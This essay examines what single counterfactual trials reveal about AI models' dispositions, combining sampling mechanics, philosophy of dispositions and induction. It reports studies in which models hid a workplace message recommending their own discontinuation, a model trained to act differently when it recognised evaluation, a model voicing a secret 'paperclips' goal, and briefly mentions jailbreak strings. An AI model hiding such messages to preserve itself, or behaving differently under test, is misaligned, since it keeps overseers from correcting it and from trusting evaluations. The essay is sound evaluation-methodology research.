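# What a single counterfactual trial can show about an AI model's standing disposition

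## Runs, conditions and the claims drawn from them

In a counterfactual trial, an evaluator presents an AI model with a situation it is not actually in, to learn what it would do if the situation were real. AI developers, government institutes and academic groups run these trials because much of the behaviour that worries them would occur in situations that are rare, dangerous or yet to happen. Evaluators usually want to learn about a standing disposition, which is a lasting property of the model that makes it tend to act in a certain way whenever some condition holds. A trial records only what the model did on one or a few occasions, so inferring a disposition from it requires an argument.

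Some researchers think this argument has often been weak. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compared research on AI "scheming" (the covert pursuit of goals that humans did not intend) with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language, and objected that both relied on anecdotes and lacked proper control conditions. But whether a single anecdote is useful depends on the conclusion someone wants to draw from it. To see which conclusions are possible, one needs to know how a model comes to produce one output rather than another.

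### Tokens, sampling and temperature

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark, and each model has a fixed vocabulary of them, typically tens or hundreds of thousands. Given all the text so far, the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. A formula, the softmax, turns these scores into probabilities. A further piece of software, the decoder, then picks one token and appends it to the text, and the computation starts again on the longer text. If z(i) is the score of token i, its probability is

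p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary and T is the temperature, a number that the operator sets. A low temperature piles the probability onto the highest-scoring token, and a high one spreads it out. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why AI systems vary, work through a toy customer-support assistant with four possible next tokens, whose scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0:

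| Temperature | Look up the order | Escalate the case | Ask for clarification | Deny the request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.869 | 0.087 | 0.043 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.637 | 0.202 | 0.142 | 0.019 |
| 2 | 0.453 | 0.255 | 0.214 | 0.079 |

The scores are the same in every row. At temperature 1, the assistant looks up the order about 64 times in 100 and denies the request about twice. Someone who saw only a denial would have seen something the assistant really does, but would have a badly wrong idea of what it usually does.

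The draw comes from a pseudo-random number generator, which produces random-looking numbers from a starting value called the seed. In principle, a run can therefore be repeated exactly by using the same seed, model, text and numerical conditions, but commercial services often cannot keep all of these fixed.

Even at temperature 0, identical inputs often give different outputs. The formula does not allow T = 0, so in practice the setting makes the decoder take the highest-scoring token every time, which should make the outputs identical. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), by Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines, reports a test that sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to an open-weight Qwen model at temperature 0 and got 80 different completions. All of them agreed for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace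 as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

Completions of the same prompt can differ because computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the last digits of a sum. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects that order. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, a change in the last digits can reverse their ranking, and the model then continues a different text. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) gives the same explanation. When He and colleagues substituted routines whose order of addition does not depend on the batch, all 1,000 completions were identical.

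Above temperature 0, the same rounding shifts the probabilities. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports that the shift is negligible for probabilities close to 0 or 1 but significant between 0.2 and 0.8, where more than one continuation can be likely. Temperature 0 discards every continuation but the top-scoring one, so an evaluator who uses it to get tidier results learns less about a system that its operators will run at temperature 1.

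### What an agent adds

An agent is a language model inside a program that lets it act. The program reads the model's output, and if the output contains a tool call (a search, a database query, an instruction to send an email), it executes the call, adds the result to the model's input and calls the model again. A run is one complete execution of a model or agent from a given starting input. An agent's run can include dozens of model calls, each building on the results of earlier ones.

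Small differences can therefore grow. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes two runs of a coding agent at temperature 0, both given the task of adding a feature to Django, a framework for building websites. The first 93 tokens were the same. Then one run continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other with "Let me check the Django source code". The first run searched one file whose location it had assumed, put its change in the wrong place and failed. The second searched the whole directory, found the right place and succeeded. Two transcripts cannot prove that the difference in wording caused the different outcomes, but they show how it could have, since the wording led to different searches, which returned different text for the model to read. Runs can also diverge before the agent faces a hard decision. For one agent in the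 same study, the median point at which two runs first differed was token 5 at temperature 1 and token 56 at temperature 0.

Agents' behavior also varies between runs because their environment changes. Hydari and Iqbal point out that fixing the random seed does not keep a web page from changing or prevent a timeout. Rerunning an agent against a live database is therefore a new experiment, unless someone has frozen the database.

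### The message-sorting example

In an invented example, an evaluator sets up a scenario in which an AI assistant sorts a company executive's incoming messages, passing on the important ones and dismissing the rest. One message, from one of the executive's colleagues, recommends that the company replace the assistant. The assistant can pass the message on or hide it. The evaluator runs the scenario once, and the assistant hides the message.

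That run is a trial, meaning a run made under a stated condition to test a claim about the model. The condition is the feature of the situation that the claim is about, which here is that a message recommends the assistant's replacement. The scenario is the concrete situation in which the condition holds, including the full wording of every message and the exact tools available. Many different scenarios can meet the same condition. The recommendation might come from the head of finance or an intern, cite costs or misconduct, and appear among five other messages or five hundred.

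Real research includes a close counterpart to this case. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, tested 23 language models from 2024 and 2025 in 11 artificial environments. In one of them, the model sorts workplace chat messages for a chief executive, and one message recommends discontinuing the model. Across all models, that message was suppressed in 2,178 of 38,783 runs, or about 6%. The rate varied widely between models. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro suppressed the message in 267 of 1,086 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5 in none of 347.

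Evaluators use "counterfactual" for two different procedures. In a constructed situation, the evaluator invents everything, including any executive or company, and asks what the model does in circumstances of this type. In a replay, the evaluator starts from a recorded run, changes one thing, and asks what would have happened on that particular occasion. Suppose an assistant has been at work for months, and one day's log shows it passing on a colleague's note about a software licence. The evaluator swaps that note for one recommending that the assistant be replaced, leaves the rest of the day as it was, and lets the model continue from there.

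A replay is based on a real log, which makes it more realistic than an invented office scenario. But if the log lacks tool results or instructions that the model saw, the evaluator has to fill the gaps, and the replay becomes more like a constructed situation. Sampling can also make a replay end differently from the original even when nothing has been changed, so a different ending after a change does not by itself show that the change caused it.

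### Four claims that one run may be offered for

Someone holding the transcript in which the assistant hid the message might be asserting any of these:

1. A possibility claim: this model can hide a message recommending its replacement, at least sometimes.
2. A claim about the local rate, the probability of the behaviour in a single scenario: with exactly these messages and tools, the model hides the recommendation in more than half of runs.
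3. A claim about the general rate, the probability across a range of scenarios: when a message recommends its replacement, whatever the office and the wording, the model hides it in more than half of runs.
4. An effect claim: the model hides this message more often because it recommends replacement than it would hide a similar message about something else.

The possibility claim is the easiest to support and the hardest to refute. It is false only if the behaviour never occurs, and no finite number of runs in which the assistant passes the message on can establish that. Taken literally, the claim is nearly empty, because softmax gives every token a probability above zero, so almost any text is possible unless the decoder cuts off unlikely tokens. People who make the claim mean something stronger, roughly that the behaviour occurs often enough to notice and without anyone asking for it. Summerfield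 and colleagues distinguish capability, what a system can do, from propensity, what it tends to attempt, and note that a system may do something when instructed but show no tendency towards it otherwise. If the evaluator's prompt had told the assistant to keep bad news from the executive, the run would show little more than an ability to hide messages. The claim would also lose its support if the transcript were misleading, for example because a software fault dismissed the message.

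A claim about the local rate is false if the true probability of the behaviour in that one scenario, at those settings, differs from the stated one. A single run cannot show a rate, because the behaviour either occurs or does not, so checking the claim requires running the identical scenario many times. Järviniemi and colleagues did this for a subset of their configurations, making 30 runs of each.

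A claim about the general rate has to specify which scenarios count and how much each counts. If scenario s has weight w(s) and local rate r(s), and the weights add up to 1, the general rate is the sum of w(s) × r(s). The claim can be wrong because the local rates are lower than supposed or because the weights don't suit the purpose. Järviniemi and colleagues concede that no choice of weights is canonical. They drew the features of each run at random but favoured values that they expected to bring out the behaviour, and they had already modified the environments until some bad behaviour appeared. Their 6% is therefore a general rate over a deliberately provocative mix of scenarios, not an estimate of how often assistants in actual offices suppress such messages.

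The effect claim compares behaviour under two conditions, and its meaning depends on which alternative is chosen. A single run covers only one condition. The claim is false if the rate stays the same when the evaluator changes only the feature in question. Järviniemi and colleagues tested two variants of the chat environment in which the unwelcome message recommended cancelling planned improvements to the AI, or cancelling its planned rollout, instead of discontinuing it. The suppression rate hardly changed, at about 5% in both variants and 6% in the original. For Claude Opus 4.1, a model from Anthropic, the rates were 23% and 22% in the variants and 22% in the original. Anyone who saw that model hide the discontinuation message and concluded that the threat of discontinuation had provoked it would have been wrong, because the model hid the other two messages about as often. All three messages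 were bad news for the AI, so the comparison does not show whether a message with no bearing on the AI's future would have been suppressed as often.

None of the claims about rates and effects follows from another. A model might hide the message in nearly every run of one scenario and almost never in other scenarios. A recommendation of replacement might raise the rate of hiding from 1% to 5%, which is a large effect even though the behaviour remains rare.

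### The same scenario again, or a different one

People who read a striking transcript naturally ask, "Would it do that again?" That question covers both whether the model would hide the message again in this scenario and whether it would hide such a message in other scenarios where the condition holds.

The answers can be far apart, as this invented example of two models shows. Model A hides the message in 20% of runs, whatever the scenario. Model B hides it in every run of one in five scenarios and never in the others. If all scenarios count equally, both models have a general rate of 20%, so an evaluator who runs one randomly chosen scenario once is equally likely to see either model hide the message. If the evaluator does see this and runs the same scenario 100 more times, model A will hide the message about 20 times and model B all 100 times. Despite its higher rate in that scenario,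 model B is no more likely than model A to hide the message in a new one.

Statisticians of AI evaluation have begun to insist on distinguishing a model's performance on the tasks tested from its performance on similar tasks. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) treats an evaluation as two draws, first of a task and then of an attempt at it. More attempts at the same tasks can make the estimated success rate on those tasks as precise as desired, but they don't reduce the uncertainty about untried tasks. *New Report* (2026), from the US standards institute NIST, separates benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider population of similar questions. Its margins of error are wider for generalized accuracy, and two models can differ reliably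 in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

The practical importance of the second question depends on how sensitive the model is to details that vary between scenarios, and the evidence on this is mixed. When Järviniemi and colleagues reworded a user's instructions, the behaviour hardly changed. But whether a security alert read as theatrical had a large effect on whether the model dismissed it as spam. Every run of a single scenario contains both kinds of detail, so repeating it cannot show which ones affect the behaviour.

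## What a standing disposition is

Model B hides the message in only one scenario in five. Whether that makes it disposed to hide messages recommending its replacement depends on what a disposition is. Philosophers have argued about that since the 1920s, mostly using glasses and electrical wires as examples, and the same difficulties come up in testing AI models.

A glass that never leaves its cupboard can still be fragile, because fragility concerns what would happen if someone struck it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) separates everyday words such as "fragile", which leave the trigger and the response unstated, from explicit descriptions such as "disposed to break when struck". In AI evaluation, "deceptive" and "self-preserving" are everyday words in this sense. A trial gives direct evidence only about an explicit description, such as "disposed to hide a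 message when it recommends replacement".

### The simple analysis and its counterexamples

The most straightforward account is the simple conditional analysis, which Gilbert Ryle, Nelson Goodman and W. V. Quine endorsed. It holds that a thing is disposed to M when C if and only if it would M if C. If this were right, one well-made trial of a predictable system would show whether it had the disposition, because the evaluator could bring about C and see whether M followed.

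C. B. Martin's counterexample, published in 1994, is a dead wire connected to a device he called an electro-fink. The device detects when a conductor is about to touch the wire and makes the wire live, so current would flow if a conductor touched it, even though the wire is dead until then. On a reverse cycle, the device makes a live wire go dead at the first touch, so the wire has the disposition to conduct but would not conduct if touched. In *Finkish Dispositions* (1997), Lewis observed that the reversed device could be little more than a fast circuit-breaker. In both versions, the test changes whether the wire has the disposition the tester is looking for.

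A trial can also change a model's state. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) identifies a direction in language models' internal activity that corresponds to their default character as a helpful assistant, and reports that some natural conversations make a model drift away from that character. Marks, Lindsey and Olah note in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026), an essay from Anthropic, that emotional conversations can do this. Suppose the evaluator, to make the scenario vivid, has the executive confide in the assistant for forty messages before the recommendation arrives. If the assistant then hides the recommendation, the build-up may have created the tendency the evaluator meant to detect.

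The parallel with the wire isn't exact, because a conversation changes the activity that the model's weights (the numbers that training sets) produce, but not the weights themselves. If we are testing the model as it runs in this conversation, then the conversation has altered the thing under test. If we are testing the weights, the conversation is just part of the condition.

Mark Johnston and Alexander Bird give a different counterexample, a fragile glass in protective packing. The glass would not break if struck, but it is still fragile. The packing blocks the process by which a blow would break the glass but, unlike a fink, does not change the glass's structure. Johnston called this a mask. A model has a masked disposition if it is disposed to hide the message but passes it on because the office looks like a test.

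Marks and colleagues describe a harmless experiment with this structure. Researchers trained a Llama Nemotron model on documents stating that it adds type hints (optional labels in Python code) only during evaluations. The model then added them when a prompt said or implied that it was being evaluated. Someone who ran the model only in tests it could recognise would not see how it writes code the rest of the time.

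The opposite case is a mimicker, which produces the behaviour in a thing that lacks the disposition. Lewis's example is a styrofoam dish that makes a distinctive sound when someone strikes it. A man called the Hater of Styrofoam hears the sound, comes over and tears the dish apart. So the dish would break if struck, even though it isn't fragile.

In an AI trial, the text of the scenario can play the Hater's part. Marks and colleagues report that when Claude Opus 4's reasoning began with a ready-made phrase about taking care not to reveal its secret goal, the model completed the sentence with "making paperclips". They find it extremely implausible that anything in the model's later training encouraged that goal, and suggest that the model drew on well-known stories about AI. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) raises the possibility that models may also treat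 some test prompts as exercises in writing fiction. Similarly, Summerfield and colleagues argue that research on scheming often credits models with beliefs and goals that the findings do not support.

### Lewis's repair and the defence of the simple analysis

Lewis solved the problem of finks by keeping the conditional and adding a requirement about the thing's intrinsic properties. On his analysis, a thing has a disposition at a given time if it then has some intrinsic property B that would combine with the stimulus to cause the response if the stimulus arrived and the thing kept B for long enough. B must also be the thing's whole contribution to the cause. For a live wire, B might be its free electrons. The reversed electro-fink would remove B, but current would flow if B stayed, so the wire counts as live. The dead wire has no suitable B until the device supplies one, so it counts as dead.

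Lewis treats dispositions as intrinsic, so physically identical objects have the same ones. He imagines a sorcerer who has resolved to make one glass from a production line unbreakable the moment anyone strikes it. Until then the sorcerer does nothing, and the glass is physically identical to the others. Lewis argues that if the others are fragile, this one is too. By the same reasoning, two copies of a model's weights have the same dispositions even if a filter deletes one copy's harmful outputs.

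Masks and mimickers are still counterexamples to the repaired analysis. A packed glass is fragile, but when someone strikes it, it keeps its molecular structure and doesn't break. The styrofoam dish keeps the structure that makes the sound, and this structure is one of the causes of its destruction, so the analysis wrongly counts the dish as disposed to break. Lewis replied that such cases only show how much detail about the stimulus and the response is part of the meaning of particular words. A poison is something that kills if a person swallows it without the antidote. A fragile thing breaks by a certain direct process, and the Hater's intervention isn't a process of that kind. But other words, such as "lethal", don't require a direct process. People call HIV a lethal virus even though it kills by weakening the body's defences against other infections.

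This last contrast affects how to interpret a trial. Suppose the assistant hid the message only because the scenario read like a thriller and hiding it was the obvious next event. The run would mislead someone who wants to know whether the assistant is scheming, because the answer depends on the process behind the behavior. An executive who wants to know whether important messages will arrive has less reason to care about the process, provided that real messages could also trigger it.

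Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen defend the simple analysis by rejecting the verdicts on which the counterexamples rely. They hold that while the glass is in its packing, it is not disposed to break when struck. It is disposed to break when struck without packing, and the matching conditional is true. They treat the other cases the same way, so a dish within earshot of the Hater is disposed to break. On their view, two physically identical wires can differ in whether they are live, depending on what someone has connected to them. Lewis thought this clearly wrong, although the Stanford Encyclopedia points out that his own reply about masks has a similar consequence.

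Evaluators can use Choi and Gundersen's wording without settling the metaphysics of dispositions. One model can be disposed to pass the message on when it recognises a test and disposed to hide it when it doesn't. Stating both conditions shows that a run in a recognisable test is evidence about only the first disposition.

### A share of the cases

Manley and Wasserman (2008), in *On linking dispositions and conditionals*, argue that no single conditional can capture a disposition, however carefully it is specified. They imagine a sturdy concrete block with one weak spot. If it lands on a particular corner, at exactly the right angle and force, a chain reaction breaks it. If the conditional specified that drop, it would be true, and the block would wrongly count as fragile. Language models have weak spots of this kind. Marks and colleagues cite work in which an automated search found strings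 of near-nonsense that make models comply with harmful requests. A single conditional also can't express that one glass is more fragile than another, because it is either true or false.

Their alternative is that a thing is disposed to M when C if it would M in a suitable proportion of C-cases. A C-case is one specific way for C to hold, with everything that could affect the outcome specified. For the message-sorting assistant, each scenario with its full text and tools is roughly a C-case. Finks, masks and mimickers need no special treatment, because they are present in some cases and absent from others. The concrete block would break in too few cases to count as fragile. A crystal glass that would survive one unusual fall is still fragile, because it would break in many other cases.

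If the disposition is a proportion, a trial shows the outcome in only one of an enormous number of cases, whereas on the simple analysis the disposition is a matter of what happens if C, and a trial makes C happen. A run in which the assistant hides the message shows that the proportion isn't zero, but the evaluator needs further grounds for thinking that the other cases resemble this one.

What counts as a "suitable" proportion depends on the context of the claim. Manley and Wasserman's first version required most cases, which would be too strict for many purposes. An executive might reasonably say an assistant is disposed to hide bad news if it does so one time in ten. A harder problem, raised in the Stanford Encyclopedia, is that there are infinitely many C-cases, some of which presumably count for more than others, and nobody has a principled way to compare shares of them. Evaluators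 face the same problem when they choose the weights in a general rate.

Models that sample their output add a further complication. Model A hides the message in 20% of runs of every scenario, so in any given scenario we can say only that it might hide the message, not that it would. Taken literally, the proportion of cases in which it would hide the message is therefore zero. Vetter (2011) makes this objection in *On Linking Dispositions and Which Conditionals?*, using an object that has a 99% chance of breaking in any fall. The object is surely fragile, but no fall is certain to break it.

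Manley and Wasserman suggest replacing "would" with "would probably", which requires two thresholds, one for the share of cases and another for the probability within a case. If the threshold within a case is one half, model A reaches it in no scenario and model B reaches it in a fifth of them. Vetter prefers to define each case so finely that it includes how chance turned out. A single proportion is then enough, and both models score 20%. Vetter's version is simpler, and Vetter asks what the extra threshold would explain. For AI models, it separates a model that would usually do something else if someone reran the scenario from one that would do the same again.

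### A function rather than a number

Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, treat a disposition as the whole relation between features of the context and the probability of the behaviour. They write it as

p(v | π, θ),

where v is the behaviour, π stands for the features of the context and θ for the system's own properties. If the probability varies with the difficulty of the task, such as the number of digits in a sum, the disposition is a capability. If it varies with incentives, such as whether anyone is watching, it is a propensity. To measure either, an evaluator keeps the system fixed, varies π and records how often the behaviour occurs.

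For the message-sorting assistant, the evaluator could vary how directly the message threatens the assistant's position, and whether the executive ever looks through the dismissed messages. Suppose the rates of hiding were as follows (all of these numbers are invented):

| Level | What the message does | Executive checks | Executive never checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Discusses a software licence | 2% | 2% |
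| 1 | Asks whether the assistant is worth its cost | 2% | 6% |
| 2 | Suggests trying a rival product | 3% | 17% |
| 3 | Recommends replacing the assistant | 4% | 40% |
| 4 | Announces the replacement for tonight | 6% | 69% |

The last column follows the curve p = 1/(1 + exp(4 − 1.2x)), where x is the level. At level 3, the exponent is 4 − 3.6 = 0.4. exp(0.4) is about 1.49, so p is 1/2.49, or 40%. When the executive checks, the coefficient of x drops from 1.2 to 0.3 and the curve is nearly flat.

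Suppose a second invented model hides 40% of all messages, whatever they say. In a single run at level 3 with no checking, both models are equally likely to hide the message. But the first model responds to threats and to the absence of oversight, while the second is just bad at sorting messages. The evaluator can see this difference only by trying other levels. At level 0, the first model hides 2% of messages and the second still hides 40%.

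Voudouris and colleagues set out four steps for such a measurement. The evaluator must define the system exactly, propose which features of the context affect the behaviour, put those features on a scale, and then map the probabilities. The levels in the table must therefore come from the content of the messages. If the evaluator ranked messages by how often the model hid them, the curve would rise by construction.

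Defining the system is a practical way to deal with masks. Voudouris and colleagues note that a fragile glass in a protective box is still fragile, but that the glass and the glass-plus-box are different things to measure. The same is true of a bare model and a product that wraps it in filters. An evaluator may have good reason to test either, as long as they report which one they tested.

Voudouris and colleagues also hope that a curve measured in safe conditions will predict behaviour in conditions too dangerous to test, much as engineers estimate a material's strength without breaking it. Such predictions depend on knowing the shape of the curve. In the invented example, a straight line fitted to levels 0 to 2 with no checking predicts a rate of about 31% at level 4, less than half the true figure. They concede that there is no mature theory yet of which features of context matter for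 AI models, and their worked examples contain no data. One of these examples also shows how easily a label can fail to match what someone measures. They present it as a propensity for honesty, but they propose to count whether the model gives forbidden advice.

### Too much of a propensity, or too little

*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) reports data collected using a model of propensity built for tasks that have a right answer. More of a capability normally helps performance, but too much or too little of a propensity can hurt it. In the paper's example, a system chooses between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The average payoffs are $10, $15 and $5, so the second option is best. A reckless system takes the 1% chance, and an overcautious one takes the certain $10. Similarly, an assistant that sorts messages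 loses important ones if it is too ready to dismiss them, and is no use if it is so reluctant that it passes on everything.

Each task accordingly has a band of suitable propensity, with a lower limit l and an upper limit u. If θ now stands for the system's position on the propensity scale, its probability of success is

P = A × σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ)),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)). The factor containing l falls towards zero when θ is far below the band, and the factor containing u does so when θ is far above it. The number a sets how sharp the edges are, and A scales the curve so that it peaks at 1 in the middle of the band. If u is infinite, too much is never harmful and the formula reduces to a standard one for capabilities. Given the bands and a record of successes and failures on many tasks, the evaluator can estimate θ as the value that makes the record most probable.

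Romero-Alvarado and colleagues applied this to 12 language models and four propensities: preferring red to blue, avoiding risk, introversion, and giving opinions on subjects one knows nothing about. They tested each propensity with about 250 multiple-choice questions, easy enough that ability would rarely determine the answer. The models' defaults differed widely. On a scale from roughly −3 (extreme risk-seeking) to +3 (extreme caution), Llama 3.2 scored −2.79 and Llama 3.3 scored 0.78.

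The more important test is whether propensities help predict behaviour on tasks not designed to measure them. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues trained classifiers to predict which questions a model would get right on six existing benchmarks. Some classifiers used only ratings of the abilities each question demands, and others also used ratings of the propensities it calls for. On a benchmark left out of the training, adding the propensity ratings raised the classifiers' accuracy by 0.019, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and 10 of the 12 models showed a gain. When the classifiers had trained on questions from all six benchmarks, the gain was only 0.0015, which chance could easily explain. This is some evidence that propensities carry over to new tasks, but the effect is small.

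A follow-up paper, *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026), extends the materials to 28 propensities, including altruism and the need for power. As a check, a language model rated the band for each of 8,374 questions without seeing the intended one. It matched both limits of the intended band exactly for 30.5% of the questions and came within one level on both for 83.2%. Because the scale has only seven levels, these results suggest that individual questions are rather imprecise measures.

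### Whether context selects the disposition

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues also tried to shift the models with system prompts, which are instructions placed before a conversation, asking for seven degrees of each propensity. In 37 of the 48 combinations of model and propensity, the correlation between the requested and measured degrees was 0.9 or higher. If a paragraph of instructions can make the same model reckless or timid, it is fair to ask whether the model has an attitude to risk at all.

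Marks and colleagues' persona selection model offers an explanation. In its initial training, a language model learns to simulate the people and characters who appear in text, because this helps it predict the text. Later training refines one of these characters, the Assistant, which is the one users mostly interact with. Fine-tuning a model to write insecure code can make it express a wish to harm people. This would be puzzling if training only taught skills, but it makes sense if the model infers what sort of character would write such code. The broader change does not appear when the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code, because a character who writes it on request is merely obedient.

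Marks and colleagues think that the Assistant's traits largely determine how an AI assistant behaves, so they do not deny that it has dispositions. But someone could extend their view and argue that the model itself has no dispositions, just a repertoire of characters, and that the context determines which one appears. On that view, a trial would reveal the character that the evaluator's own text elicited, and there would be no answer to what the model would generally do.

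There is serious evidence for this view. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn et al., 2026), five models made more than 1.2 million choices between pairs of options, such as which of two countries has better vibes or which of two outcomes is preferable. The models answered the same questions both directly and as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The task changed the answers far more than rewording or temperature did. The rates at which models traded one outcome against another, such as lives in one region against lives in another, shifted by a median factor of 2.47. *EigenBench* (2025) combined five models with five persona prompts and found that the prompt accounted for 79% of the variance in its value-alignment scores and the model for 21%. That split partly reflects how different the five personas were, but it hardly suggests that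 the model's own character dominates.

The natural reply is that a pattern of behaviour that depends on context can itself be a disposition. An electron experiences a different force at each distance from another charge, but its own charge stays the same. Voudouris and colleagues already include context in their notation, as π, and the disposition is the whole function. The results of Trhlik and colleagues fit this reply quite well. The shifts they found were systematic. Relative to its own average, each of the five models leaned towards the Global South when writing a video script and towards the Global North when asked the question on its own. The broad ordering of outcome categories also stayed the same across contexts.

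The reply is trivial if any function counts. A list that paired every possible prompt with an arbitrary response would also be a function of context, but knowing part of it would reveal nothing about the rest. Evaluators need a function regular enough that its outputs in some contexts predict its outputs in others. Whether a model has one is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between behaviours. Zare (2026), in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, sets a stricter standard, which requires trustworthy dispositions to stay stable under disturbance and changing incentives. A model whose values shift with the writing task could have a regular response function and still fail that standard.

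The other open question is what the disposition belongs to. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) ask which entity associated with a language model would be the mind, if there is one. Their candidates include the model as it runs in a single conversation and the persona, meaning a recurring profile of dispositions with an identifiable basis in the model's internal activity. The answer affects what a trial is evidence about. If the disposition belongs to a persona, a trial's result carries over to real use only where the same persona is active.

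Some evidence suggests that a model's dispositions are not confined to the Assistant persona. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a text in which a user was about to flip a coin, with heads meaning a harmless task and tails a repugnant one. The model had to continue the user's words, not reply as the Assistant. It gave "heads" a probability of 88% and "tails" 1%. Across 50 variants, it consistently favoured the outcome that the Assistant would prefer, while the same model before its later training was usually close to even. Marks and colleagues do not think that such observations settle how much of a model's behaviour its personas explain. If personas explain most of it, an evaluator who tests a model in an invented office that reads like a thriller may have found a disposition that the model does have, but that real offices would rarely trigger.

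## When a single instance is enough

If a disposition is a share of cases, or a function over them, one run is a tiny sample of it. Yet scientists sometimes generalise from a single sample without objection. In *A System of Logic* (1843), the philosopher John Stuart Mill gave the example of a chemist who announces the properties of a newly discovered substance. If we trust the chemist's accuracy, we assume that every other sample will behave in the same way. We would want the experiment repeated only if we doubted that the chemist had done it properly. Mill thought that generalisations about the colour of crows were less secure. Even if every crow ever observed had been black, he would let the word of one reliable witness who had caught a grey one outweigh all those observations.

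Mill asked why a single instance is "in some cases, sufficient for a complete induction," while in others a vast number of agreeing instances does so little to establish a general claim. He thought that anyone who could answer this had solved the problem of induction.

### Bismuth and wax

John Norton, a philosopher of science, answers that facts about the subject matter make the difference. In *A Material Theory of Induction* (2003), he compares two inferences. The first is "Some samples of bismuth melt at 271°C, so all bismuth does." The second is "Some samples of wax melt at 91°C, so all wax does." They have the same form, but the first is secure enough for chemistry textbooks to rely on and the second is fragile. This is because bismuth is an element, and samples of an element generally have the same physical properties, while "wax" is a name for various mixtures of hydrocarbons.

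On Norton's theory, a fact of this kind justifies the inference, and no general rule can replace it. A rule such as "generalise only about uniform kinds" still depends on particular facts about bismuth and wax, because without them "uniform" just means "of the sort for which this inference works".

Even when a background fact justifies generalising from one sample, the generalisation has limits. Sulfur is an element, but it has several forms with different melting points. Samples can also be alike in one respect and not in another. *The Material Theory of Induction Stated and Illustrated* (Norton, 2014) gives the example of a crystal of common salt that happens to be a perfect cube. Chemists infer that every salt crystal belongs to the cubic system, a family of shapes built on three perpendicular axes of equal length, but not that every salt crystal is a perfect cube. Crystallographers took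 generations to find a description that generalises this well, but once they had it, they could generalise from very little material. Marie Curie's laboratory processed tons of ore residue to obtain a few specks of radium salts, yet Ernest Rutherford's 1913 survey of radioactive substances reported their crystal form as a general fact.

*The Facts of the Matter* (2022) objects to Norton that the main disputes about induction are about what standards and aims it should have, and that facts do not settle those. Evaluators face a version of this problem, because facts might show that nine runs in ten go the same way but not whether that is good enough.

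Ordinary people seem to reason roughly as Norton recommends. In an experiment published in 1983, psychologists at the University of Michigan asked 46 students to imagine exploring a little-known Pacific island. The students read about an unknown bird that was blue, a tribesman who was obese and brown-skinned, and a rare element, "floridium", that conducted electricity. Some read about one specimen of each, some about three and some about twenty, and all specimens of a kind had the same properties. The students then estimated what percentage of all such birds, tribesmen or samples had each property.

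For floridium's conductivity and the tribesman's skin colour, students' most common estimate was 100%, even from a single specimen. For obesity and the bird's colour, they were more cautious after twenty specimens than they were about floridium after one. Of the 46 students, 31 explained their conductivity estimates by saying that samples of an element are alike, and their estimates averaged 98%. On obesity, 31 said that people vary, and their estimates averaged 53%. So students were more confident in generalising the man's skin colour to his tribe than in generalising his obesity.

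The experiment measured what students believed about uniformity, and such beliefs can come from ignorance. In an earlier study, students at Princeton and Rutgers watched a student make a choice and estimated how many others would make the same one. They generalised more when they thought the student attended the other university, whose students they knew less well. For the same reason, people who have read few of a model's transcripts may overestimate how similar its runs are.

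### The argument for one trial

Applied to the assistant that hid the message recommending its replacement, the argument goes like this:

1. Runs of this kind are alike in whether the assistant hides the message.
2. This run is a fair member of the kind.
3. So the assistant will hide the message in other runs of the kind.

The kind might be repeats of the identical scenario, or every scenario in which a message recommends replacement. The wider kind gives a more useful conclusion but makes the first premise harder to believe. The evaluator also has to choose the respect in which the runs are alike. The assistant's decision to dismiss the message might recur, but its exact words, like the exact shape of a salt crystal, probably will not.

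The second premise is about the specimen. *Does the Dome Defeat the Material Theory of Induction?*, a paper on Norton's theory, describes a licence as a defeasible reason (one that further information can cancel) to believe that a sample is representative, within a reasonably narrow margin of error. Suppose the evaluator went through twenty versions of the office scenario, and the assistant hid the message only in the last. That run is not representative of the wider kind, and the other nineteen are also counterexamples to the first premise. If the first premise were strictly true, hand-picking would do no harm, because every specimen would behave the same way, as every lump of bismuth melts at the same temperature.

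### How alike a model's runs are

The best reason to expect uniformity is that all copies of a given version of a model have the same weights. A psychologist has to test many people because they differ in their genes and upbringing, but an evaluator doesn't need to test a second copy of a model to check that the first was typical. But a single run doesn't show the rate at which the copies hide the message, which is the same for all of them.

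A single trial would be enough if a model's rate of giving a particular kind of response were always close to 0 or 1, and for many inputs it is. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful requests to four fairly small models (7 to 12 billion parameters). Each model received each request 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures, and another AI model labelled every reply as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, 72% to 82% of requests got the same label all 20 times.

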